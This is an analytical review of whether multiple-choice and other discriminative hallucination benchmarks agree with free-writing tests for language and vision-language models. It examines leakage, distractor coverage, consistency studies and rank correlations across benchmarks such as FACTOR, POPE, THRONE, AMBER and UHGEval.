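In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that leaks in benchmarks account for much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated some of the tests on 11 other open models. Most of the detectors examine the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer.

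As a control, they used a program that compares only the words of an answer with those of the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that any detector that did no better than this program may have been picking up differences in wording.

The figure of 0.98 is less alarming than it looks because the program can compare each answer with the reference answer. The result doesn't show that a reader without the reference answer could spot the false one. It does show a leak in the set-up that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe, where the prompt contains both the correct answer and the false one. In Li and colleagues' test, the prompt contains only one of the two, picked at random. The six-feature classifier is better evidence of a leak there because it works without the reference answer.

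A more useful result comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector, DRIFT, which scored 0.96 on the supplied answers in HaluEval but only 0.62 when a model answered freely. Changing the format alters the true answers and the labels as well as the errors, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the errors. Still, a detector can evidently be nearly perfect on falsehoods written for a test but poor on those a model produces on its own.

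Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe two of their datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as collections of freely written answers. This appears to be mostly wrong for HaluBench. According to Namjoo and colleagues, 10,000 of its 14,900 items are exact copies from HaluEval's question-answering part, with the original labels. The false answers among these copies are therefore ones that ChatGPT was instructed to write, and the six surface cues identify them with an AUROC of 0.971. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) also lists HaluBench among the benchmarks whose falsehoods a model wrote on instruction.

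This casts doubt on the best result in *PARALLAX*, where DRIFT and an older detector, SAPLMA, both reached 0.91 on HaluBench. The detectors may partly be responding to length, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu take the scores as a sign that both detect real hallucinations. The word-comparing program scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, but a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval also scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the highest score in the paper for a detector trained on one dataset and tested on another.

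The remaining dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers that models wrote from source passages under normal conditions and that experts then labelled. Almost every detector performed near chance on it, including DRIFT (0.47) and SAPLMA (0.46). Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all methods fell between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table also contains 0.78 and 0.39. Results on 500 answers from one dataset can't establish that natural errors are undetectable. DRIFT also averages over the whole answer, which could obscure one false detail in an otherwise correct text.

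### Do different models make the same errors?

A false option can be free of surface cues and still be something the tested model would never write. Liang and colleagues suspected this of falsehoods written on request.

HaluEval contains both made-to-order falsehoods and 977 replies with natural ones, all produced by ChatGPT, but its scores don't show which kind of error ChatGPT recognised more easily. As a judge, ChatGPT was right on 62.59% of the made-to-order question-answering items and 79.44% of its ordinary replies. However, 80.5% of the ordinary replies contained no hallucination, so a judge that always answered "no hallucination" would have scored higher on them than ChatGPT did.

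Marín argues that text written on instruction carries traces of the instruction, so a detector may learn those traces instead of how to recognise hallucinations. He instead had a person without expert knowledge answer questions from memory, writing down whatever came to mind. Such a person may say, for example, that GROUP BY in the database language SQL splits a query among several machines, when it groups rows by value. This produced 212 pairs of true and false answers in nine fields, averaging 55.6 and 57.3 words respectively. Nobody told this person to write falsehoods, but the false answers still contain one person's errors rather than a model's.

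Another model's errors might be a better substitute, provided that models hallucinate in similar ways. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model invented a concept, for example in physics, and wrote a multiple-choice question about it. Other models chose the first model's "correct" option far more often than chance, even though the concept didn't exist. Models evidently tend to favor the same plausible-sounding answers. They may also have used surface cues, since the same model wrote both the "correct" option and the distractors.

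*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on existing benchmarks and other tasks. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

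In these results, however, the models chose from fixed options, which makes them agree more than they would if they wrote their own answers. Suppose one model would date Tarn Skerry to 1859 and another to 1862. If the only wrong options are 1868, 1874 and 1887, both models may well choose 1868, the nearest year. This would count as the same error, although the models would have written different ones.

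Adi Simhi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, draw much the same distinction as Kim and colleagues, between facts that a model lacks and facts that it knows but gets wrong anyway. They found that different models hallucinated on different examples, so they recommend training detectors on datasets built separately for each model.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because models can fail on partly different questions and still tend to give the same wrong answer where both fail. Agreement is probably greatest on popular misconceptions, which models learn from much the same human text. When a question asks for an obscure date, no wrong year stands out, so two models should be less likely to give the same one. If so, TruthfulQA's hand-written misconceptions are closer to models' own errors than an arbitrary wrong date is.

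### How much overlap would be enough?

What matters for a choosing-format test is how often the tested model's own error appears among the distractors. Take a simplified case in which a model always writes its most probable answer, never abstains and takes a test with likelihood scoring. Assume also that it gives each option the same probability as it would when writing. Let *h* be the share of questions on which the model writes a false answer, and *f* the share of test items it fails. Let *c*, the coverage, be the share of its false answers that appear among the distractors for the same question. Then

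*c* · *h* ≤ *f* ≤ *h*

The left side holds because the model assigns its own error a higher probability than the truth, so it fails every item that contains that error. The right side holds because the model fails an item only if it assigns some distractor a higher probability than the truth, and in that case it would not have written the truth either.

If a model fails a fraction *f* of the items and coverage is *c*, its hallucination rate lies between *f* and *f*/*c*. For a model that fails 12% of the items, the range is 12% to 15% when coverage is 80%, and 12% to 60% when coverage is 20%. Coverage must be at least 91% for the top of the range to be no more than 1.1 times the bottom.

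Errors from a single other model would probably not reach that level. Suppose a researcher takes one distractor per question from a drafting model's written errors. On the questions that the tested model gets wrong, the drafting model also errs 70% of the time, and when both err, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Coverage is then 42%. The 60% is the agreement rate from *Correlated Errors* and is probably too high for free writing, and the 70% is invented. Pooling errors from many models would raise coverage.

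Ranking models requires less coverage than measuring a rate, but coverage has to be similar for every model. Suppose model A hallucinates on 20% of questions with 90% coverage, and model B on 30% with 40% coverage. If each fails only the items that contain its own error, A fails 18% and B fails 12%, so the test ranks B first even though it hallucinates more. This could easily happen if the distractors came from A or a closely related model.

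No fixed degree of overlap is therefore enough for every purpose. To measure how well the distractors cover a model's errors, a researcher has to collect the model's written answers and check them, which is already a generative test. A multiple-choice version saves work only if its distractors also cover the errors of models whose written answers nobody has checked.

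## Experiments that test one model on the same facts in both formats

A distractor that the tested model would never write can still be useful if models that reject it also tend to write the truth. To check this, researchers have to test one model on the same facts in both formats. Muhlgay and colleagues did this in 2023 with their benchmark, FACTOR, and their result is the strongest direct evidence in favour of discriminative tests. But experiments on newer chat models have found large gaps between results in the two formats.

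### Ranking sentences, then writing them

FACTOR uses likelihood scoring to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a document's real next sentence than to each of three false versions of it. For example, in a Wikipedia article about a man called Donne, the real sentence is that after completing his term he "became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, writes the false versions. It first describes a small edit, such as changing 1985 to 1987 or "became" to "declined the position of", and then writes the edited sentence. Other edits change who did something, what a pronoun refers to, or the order of two events.

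Two other models discard sentences that don't contradict the original and sentences that read badly. When Muhlgay and colleagues checked a sample of the Wikipedia items by hand, 97.6% of the remaining sentences were false and 94.0% were fluent. About one in eight contradicted itself, so a model could reject it without knowing the fact. The best of the 17 models they tested got 58.0% of the Wikipedia items right, compared with 25% for guessing.

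Muhlgay and colleagues then had two of these models write freely. GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B predict Wikipedia text about equally well but score 53.5% and 57.7% on FACTOR. For each model, they took 100 pairs of a true and a false sentence in which the model ranked the true one higher, and 100 in which it ranked the false one higher. For each pair, the model continued the article three times from the point where the two sentences diverge. If the false sentence about Donne has him declining the post, for example, the model continues from "After completing his term, he".

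This produced 1,200 continuations. The team dropped 14.5% of them, either for bad formatting or because the supposedly false sentence didn't contradict the true one. They labelled the rest by hand as true or false about the fact in question, or neutral for any that didn't mention it.

| Model | Sentence it preferred | Neutral | True | False | True, leaving out neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | The true one | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
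| OPT-66B | The false one | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | The true one | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | The false one | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |

A model's choice between a true and a false sentence predicts whether it will get the fact right in its own writing. When OPT-66B mentioned the fact, it was correct ten times as often when it had preferred the true sentence as when it had preferred the false one. Each comparison is within one model, so the result can't arise merely because better models do better on every test.

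But even after a right choice, most of the continuations that mentioned the fact were false (53.4% for OPT-66B and 70.0% for GPT-J). Most of the falsehoods also followed right choices, because right choices were so common. The paper's averages imply that each model chose the true sentence in about 80% of pairs. If OPT-66B wrote one continuation for each of 100 pairs, it would produce about 20 falsehoods on the 80 facts it had chosen correctly and about nine on the other 20, so checking only the failed items would miss more than two-thirds of the falsehoods.

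How much better OPT-66B did than GPT-J depends on whether neutral continuations are counted. Without them, OPT-66B was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-J 24.8%, which agrees with their FACTOR scores. But OPT-66B's lead came mainly from writing more true statements. About 28% of all its continuations were false about the fact, compared with 30.5% for GPT-J.

The experiment is also small and old. The 4.6% figure rests on only about six true continuations, and both systems are base models from 2021 and 2022 that weren't trained to answer questions or abstain. More than half of the continuations were neutral, and the team didn't check them for other falsehoods. Each pair also contained just one false sentence, so a model could reject it and still write a different error, like the model in the toy case that rejects every distractor but writes 1859.

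### The same questions without the options

The simplest paired experiment for current chat models removes the options from a multiple-choice test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this with 2,576 medical exam questions. In September 2026 they tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each written answer matched the reference answer. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models with special medical training, had the two largest drops.

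Guessing explains part of this gap. A model that knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 63%, which leaves about 19 of the 31 percentage points unexplained.

Another part probably comes from the questions. Medical exams often ask for the best of the listed treatments, so a sensible written answer can differ from the key. The judge decided only whether answers matched, so the unmatched half will include some abstentions and reasonable alternatives as well as hallucinations.

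Having memorized the test seems to matter less. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four, which suggests they had seen some of the questions before. But their multiple-choice accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct.

The gap was smaller for questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the formats on 850 pairs of responses from six models, all about the news of one day in April 2026. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The six models ranked in the same order in both formats.

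### What the options add

Multiple-choice options can help a model recall a fact that it has stored but doesn't produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight responses to each question. The researchers first checked whether a model had stored a fact by having it complete the passage that leads up to the fact. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts.

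Calderon and colleagues then asked four open questions about each fact without the passage. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly most of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed this test on 25–33% of the facts when they answered without first reasoning in writing. These figures are not hallucination rates, because a model can answer three of the questions perfectly and still fail. But fewer than 5% of responses were incomplete, unattempted or impossible to grade, so when the models failed, they usually gave a wrong answer. This may be because the instructions told them to reply with an answer only.

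Two of the four open questions reversed the direction of the original text. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the answer to the direct question is the club and the answer to the reverse question is the band. Models did worse on reverse questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose from four options, so a multiple-choice test would not detect this weakness.

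Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts. The gap between the formats should therefore be smaller for models that reason at length before they reply, at least on questions of this kind.

Options can also correct an answer that the model has already got wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave three frontier models the same problems with and without options. Without options, the models wrote code to calculate the answer. On some problems where this answer was far off, the model reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not among the options.

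The same could happen with the Tarn Skerry lighthouse, which keepers first lit in 1871. A model that has learned 1872 instead would write that false year if asked an open question. Given the options 1868, 1871, 1874 and 1887, it may well choose 1871 as the closest. The test then records a correct answer because the model's error is not among the options.

How much a model gains from the options depends on when it sees them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. When models could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text performance. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text level. A researcher who must use multiple choice can therefore reduce this gap by asking for the reasoning first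 and showing the options afterwards. However, the benchmarks included many mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as obscure dates.

Forced choice can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model can't abstain. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 open questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 30. If it has to guess on those 30 with four options each, it gets 22 or 23 of them wrong. If it also gets the same 10 wrong again, its multiple-choice error rate is about 32%, more than three times its hallucination rate of 10%. The news study treats multiple-choice accuracy as an upper bound on accuracy in free answers, which is usually reasonable, but this doesn't make the share of wrong choices a lower bound on hallucination.

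### When choosing is harder than writing

In the experiments so far, models did better when they were given answer options. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite observation, that models can write impressive text and then fail simple tests of whether they understand it. The paper argues that people usually need to understand something before they can write about it that well.

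West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and logical inference. In the generative version, the models wrote responses, and crowd workers judged whether these and reference responses written by people were correct. In the discriminative version, the models and crowd workers had to choose the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing them. On seven, both models did.

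The choosing scores depended heavily on the distractors. When GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article from a set of options, it scored 100% if the wrong summaries were about something else and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People scored consistently well on both versions. Changing the distractors doesn't change what GPT-4 would write, so at most one of these scores can match how reliably it writes summaries.

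The paradox is weaker evidence about hallucination. An open task such as continuing a dialogue has many acceptable responses, but its multiple-choice version has only one, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. Few of the tasks require a model to recall a specific fact. The paradox also concerns how models compare with people, so it doesn't imply that a model writes correctly more often than it chooses correctly. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, so the results, particularly the 19%, may not hold for current models.

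### How often a model endorses its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's judgment agrees with its own written answer. They call the model the "generator" when it writes an answer and the "validator" when it judges that answer.

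For some tasks, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model for both a correct and an incorrect answer, then checked whether it could tell which was which. If they had only asked whether its answer was correct, a model that always says yes would have appeared perfectly consistent. For trivia questions, the model wrote a correct and a misleading answer and then had to pick the correct one. Picking at random gives 50%.

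| Model | Trivia questions | Average over all tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 59.9% |

The low averages come mostly from tasks such as changing one number in an equation to reach a given total. On trivia, the task closest to a hallucination test, GPT-4 rarely gave inconsistent answers.

However, a model can agree with itself and still be wrong, so consistency doesn't measure whether it can spot its own errors. A model that writes 1859 for Tarn Skerry and then picks 1859 over its own misleading answer counts as consistent, whether or not that date is right. High consistency even implies that a model endorses many of its errors. GPT-4 failed to endorse 4.7% of its trivia answers. If 10% of those answers were false (an invented figure), it must have endorsed more than half of the false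 ones.

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) show that the share of its own answers a model endorses can be misleading. They asked small base models plain yes-or-no questions about their own answers. Gemma-2-2B endorsed 80.9% of its trivia answers but only 41.5% of the synonyms it had suggested. Llama-3.2-3B endorsed 5.0% of its answers on a task of naming the category that something belongs to, such as "insect" for a bee. Yet its probabilities of saying yes separated right categories from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, so it could evidently tell them apart but leaned heavily towards "no".

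Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues therefore prefer to compare a model's scores on many candidate answers, including ones it is unlikely to write. They correlate the model's tendency to write each answer with its tendency to accept it. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on the category task. On trivia it was 0.19, but that figure covers only correct answers, which narrows the range of scores and tends to lower a correlation.

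Training can make the two formats agree without making the model more accurate. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on cases in which its written answers and judgments agreed. This raised its consistency from 60% to over 90% and improved both the answers and the judgments. But when Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues tried a version of this method on Gemma-2-2B, the model then endorsed 99.9% of its trivia answers, while the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. All the trivia answers in the training set were correct, so the model could fit those examples by endorsing every answer.

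The paper's own method, RankAlign, trains a model to rank answers in the same order when judging as when writing. It raised the correlation between the two on trivia to 0.57. But Gemma-2-2B also became much worse at ranking the correct answer near the top when writing, with its score falling from 52.8 to 9.6 out of 100. The Llama models did not show this decline. A test that rewards agreement between the formats could therefore favour a model that writes more falsehoods.

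### Why a rarely written answer can still be one the model accepts

What a model writes and what it judges correct can differ without either being wrong. A model asked for an example of a noble gas will usually write helium and almost never oganesson, although both are correct and it should accept both. "Heart attack" is a more likely answer than "myocardial infarction" because more people say it. The probability that a model writes an answer depends on how likely the model judges it to be correct and on how common the wording is.

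Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how to separate the two. They imagine an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are valid. Asked for a right answer, it writes only what it believes to be valid, and asked for a wrong one, it writes only what it believes to be invalid. Let *a* be the probability it gives to an answer's being valid. Let *s* be how readily it picks that answer when it believes the answer valid and has to give a right one, and *s*′ how readily it picks the answer when it believes the answer invalid and has to give a wrong one. Then

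P(written as a right answer) / P(written as a wrong answer) = *a*/(1 − *a*) · *s*/*s*′

If each wording is equally common in both situations, *s* and *s*′ cancel, leaving the odds that the answer is valid. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that helium is a valid answer and equally sure of oganesson, but picks helium half the time and oganesson once in a thousand. When asked for a right answer, it writes helium with a probability of 0.495 and oganesson with a probability of 0.00099. When asked for a wrong one, the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.00001. The ratio is 99 for both answers, although the agent writes helium 500 times as often as oganesson.

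The correction helps even though real models are not ideal agents. When Gemma-2-9B was asked to name members of a category, the probability that it would write a given answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Dividing that probability by the probability that it would write the same answer when asked for a wrong one raised the AUROC to 0.81.

Likelihood scoring compares how probable each sentence is as a piece of writing. FACTOR corrects for the length of a sentence but not for how common its words are. A true sentence with a rare name can therefore score lower than a false one with a familiar name, even if the model would label the false one as false when asked. Correcting for word frequency would make the score a better measure of what the model labels as true, but it could make it a worse measure of hallucination, because a model that writes the familiar name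 has written a falsehood even if it would label the sentence as false afterwards.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues also trained models to make their corrected writing scores agree with their judgments. The trained models mostly ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than models trained with earlier methods did. But the researchers measured this on fixed sets of answers, many written by other models, and acknowledge that they have not shown any improvement in the single most probable reply a model writes.

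## Comparisons across models: do the two kinds of test rank them alike?

A test can rank models correctly even if it gets every model's hallucination rate wrong. Suppose three models hallucinate on 10%, 20% and 30% of open questions and fail 3%, 8% and 25% of multiple-choice items. The multiple-choice test understates all three rates but puts the models in the right order. Many people who consult a benchmark need only the order, because they want to choose between models or check whether a new version hallucinates less than the old one. But a hospital deciding whether any of the models is safe enough needs the actual rate.

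Comparisons of discriminative and generative tests give rank correlations from 0.2 to 1. Most cover a dozen models or fewer, so chance alone can produce a large coefficient. If two tests were unrelated, a comparison of 11 models would still give a coefficient beyond ±0.62 about one time in twenty. With nine models, the threshold is about ±0.70, and with six it is about ±0.89.

### CHAIR, POPE and THRONE

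Much of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. If the objects in a photograph are labelled, the labels can serve as an answer key for both kinds of test. Researchers often use COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of everyday objects.

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, is generative. The model writes a caption, and a program looks for names of objects in it. As *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) defines it, the score is

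CHAIR = objects named but absent / all objects named

If a caption names a dog, a frisbee, a bicycle and a bench, and the photograph contains no bench, the score is 25%.

POPE, a discriminative test from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" and counts the right answers. Half of the questions are about objects in the photograph. The rest are about absent objects, which may be chosen because they are common across the whole collection, to expose models that guess based on how common an object is.

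Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) built a stricter generative test, *THRONE*, partly because CHAIR matches words without regard to their meaning. If a model writes that a fruit display looks inviting to shoppers, CHAIR counts a hallucinated person. It can also count a toilet seat as a chair. In THRONE, a vision-language model describes each of 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. Three small language models then read the description, without seeing the photograph, and answer whether it implies that a given object is there. Each answers three wordings of the question, and THRONE counts the answer only if all nine replies agree. By human judgment, 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE flagged were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

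Kaul and colleagues tested 11 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.2 between THRONE and POPE. They argue that POPE underestimates hallucinations because it covers only 500 photographs and asks about at most 12 of the 80 objects for each. They therefore ran a complete version, POPE-C, which asks about every object in every photograph. Its rank correlation with THRONE was 0.4.

These coefficients are low, but with only 11 models they don't establish that the two kinds of test are unrelated. A coefficient of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. THRONE's ranking also changes somewhat with the photographs used. Kaul and colleagues repeated the test on a second photograph collection, Objects365, and report a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings after leaving out one outlier. With all 11 models, the correlation calculated from the published scores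 is about 0.70. A yes-or-no test could hardly be expected to match THRONE's ranking more closely than THRONE's two rankings match each other.

The abstract goes further and describes the two kinds of hallucination as "often anti-correlated". Neither coefficient supports this, since both are positive. The claim rests on three pairs of models in which one is the successor of the other. The successors generally did better on POPE but worse on THRONE. Judging by their names, these are the three pairs, with their main THRONE scores (higher is better):

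| Earlier and later model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2, Adapter-v2.1 | 68.7, 68.1 | 42.8, 42.8 |
| MiniGPT4, MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5, 75.2 | 44.9, 46.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.3, LLaVA-v1.5 | 76.5, 66.8 | 45.9, 48.4 |

Two of the three declines on COCO are tiny, and none of them recurs on Objects365, where two of the successors improved. The results suggest that progress on POPE doesn't guarantee progress in free descriptions, but they don't suggest that improving one tends to worsen the other.

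POPE scores can improve for reasons largely unrelated to how a model describes images. LLaVA-v1.3 answered yes to 98.4% of the questions about objects that were present, but only 58.0% of its yes answers were correct (its precision). Since POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, the model must also have answered yes for about 71% of the absent ones. LLaVA-v1.5 did so for only about 20%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes LLaVA-v1.5's strength on yes-or-no questions to training on prompts in a fixed format. A model can learn from such prompts to answer no more often without changing how it describes a photograph.

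### Two benchmarks that contain both tests

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found much closer agreement, although it doesn't report a rank correlation. It tested nine models on 1,004 photographs chosen to avoid the models' training data. In the generative part, the models described each photograph and a program calculated CHAIR. In the discriminative part, they answered yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and whether the objects touched each other. The score for this part is F1, which combines precision with recall. Recall here is the share of questions with the right answer "no" to which the model answers "no".

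| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | F1 on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 84.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 72.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 74.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 81.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 32.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 64.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 18.9 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still 0.80 if the discriminative score covers only questions about whether an object is present, which is what CHAIR measures. The newer versions of LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl also did better than the older ones on both tests.

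AMBER's models differ more in ability than THRONE's, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two results. Kaul and colleagues deliberately picked models of similar size for THRONE, with about seven billion parameters in the language part. AMBER includes GPT-4V, the leading model of its day, and several weak early models, and almost any two tests will rank GPT-4V above those. Without the two best models and the worst one, the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.43 among the remaining six. A user choosing between similar models therefore can't rely on the higher figure.

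Wang and colleagues also average the two parts into a single AMBER Score. F1 on the yes-or-no questions varies far more across the nine models than CHAIR on the descriptions, so the combined score ranks the models exactly as F1 does alone.

Whether two tests agree can also depend on the statistic used to score them. In *Hal-Eval*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert errors into correct captions, and asked six models whether each caption matched its photograph. The models also wrote their own descriptions, which a specially trained model checked for hallucinations. For captions with an invented object, the rank correlation between the models' scores for judging captions and their scores for writing short descriptions of COCO photographs is 0.89 if judging is scored by F1, and 0.49 if it is scored by accuracy.

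InstructBLIP accounts for most of this difference. It answered yes 98% of the time, and its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. But its F1 was 66.5, the second highest. Jiang and colleagues calculate F1 for the correct captions, and a model that nearly always says yes misses few of them. InstructBLIP also happened to rank second in short descriptions, so using F1 made the two tests agree for a reason unrelated to recognising errors.

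Rankings on a generative test can also change with the length of the descriptions. When InstructBLIP wrote about 10 tokens per photograph, 89.1% of its descriptions were free of hallucinations, compared with 69.3% of MiniGPT-4's. At about 80 tokens, the figures were 35.5% and 61.4%. A discriminative test gives only one ranking of the two models, so it can't match both results.

Jiang and colleagues also see a mismatch between the two kinds of test when errors are split by type. They define an event hallucination as an invented object with a story around it, such as a kangaroo that hops past a group of zebras. The average F1 for spotting events was 54.3, slightly higher than for other types of error. Yet events were the most common hallucinations in long descriptions, appearing in 41.2% of those that contained an error. Jiang and colleagues conclude that judging tests are unsuitable for events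 because a whole false story is easy to spot in someone else's caption. This is plausible, but the highest and lowest F1 averages were only 2.5 points apart, and InstructBLIP inflates all of them by always answering yes.

The checking also adds noise. When 15 people judged three models' descriptions of 50 photographs, their verdicts correlated at 0.47 with those of Hal-Eval's trained checker and at 0.18 with CHAIR. An unreliable generative measure will tend to correlate weakly with any other test, even a good one.

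### UHGEval: Chinese news in three formats

For text, the FACTOR comparison described earlier ranked its two models in the same order in both formats, but that would happen half the time by chance. UHGEval, which Liang and colleagues built in 2023 from Chinese news articles published between 2015 and 2017, compares 11 models. They gave the opening of each article to five Chinese models, which continued it without being told to write anything false.

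For each article, Liang and colleagues kept the three most fluent continuations and picked the one whose keywords had the fewest matches in the rest of the article. GPT-4 then marked the keywords that conflicted with the article, and people checked its labels. This left 5,141 hallucinated continuations out of 17,714 candidates. The errors therefore arose naturally, unlike those in HaluEval, although the selection favoured continuations that were likely to contain errors.

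The 11 models judged whether a continuation, or a single keyword from it, was a hallucination. They also chose between continuations with and without hallucinations, and wrote their own continuations of the articles. One measure of these texts is keyword precision, the share of keywords in the model's text that also appear in the original article.

Spearman's coefficient for *n* models without ties is

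ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For keyword judging and keyword precision, the calculation is as follows:

| Model | Keyword judging | Rank | Keyword precision | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-0613 | 70.04% | 1 | 28.47% | 7 | 36 |
| GPT4-1106 | 69.48% | 2 | 30.94% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT3.5-Turbo | 53.72% | 3 | 27.74% | 8 | 25 |
| Aquila-34B | 53.62% | 4 | 34.36% | 1 | 9 |
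| Xinyu2-70B | 52.94% | 5 | 33.93% | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen-14B | 52.86% | 6 | 32.95% | 3 | 9 |
| Baichuan2-53B | 52.13% | 7 | 26.45% | 9 | 4 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 51.63% | 8 | 25.51% | 10 | 4 |
| InternLM-20B | 50.92% | 9 | 31.10% | 4 | 25 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.80% | 10 | 24.53% | 11 | 1 |
| Xinyu-7B | 49.58% | 11 | 28.64% | 6 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 156, so ρ = 1 − 936/1,320, or about 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.51 for choosing and keyword precision. With 11 models, a correlation must reach 0.62 to differ reliably from zero, and neither does.

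The correlation across all the models may partly reflect how well each one handles Chinese. The three OpenAI models lead in keyword judging but do much worse in writing, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Chinese text in their training data. Among the eight Chinese models alone, the correlation for keyword judging rises to 0.74. This figure is also unreliable, because all eight scored between 49.6% and 53.6% on keyword judging, where guessing gives 50%, so small random differences could change their order.

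A more serious problem is that keyword precision doesn't measure hallucination directly. A true detail counts against a model if the article leaves it out. Liang and colleagues also scored the same continuations with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares with the original. Aquila-34B came first in keyword precision and last in ROUGE-L, and the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.32. If two measures of the same text disagree this much, we can't conclude much about multiple choice from a low correlation between one of them and a multiple-choice test.

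### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have better ways of checking written answers, but their results are also mixed. The six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* ranked in the same order in both formats, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence because six models have 720 possible orders. Both tests used the same questions, which removes one common reason for disagreement. However, the study measures accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

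Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that model rankings change when written answers replace multiple choice. They graded the written answers by comparing them with a reference answer. This test cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. That weakens the case for accepting an imperfect ranking to save money, at least for questions with short reference answers.

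Changing the false options seems to matter much less than removing them. *D-GEN* (2025) replaced those in MMLU with new ones written by a model. Across 21 open models, each tested with and without worked examples, the rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.99. The models ranged from weak early systems to much stronger recent ones, and such a wide spread tends to raise the correlation. The result shows that a ranking can be very stable within one format, but this stability is not evidence about what the models write.

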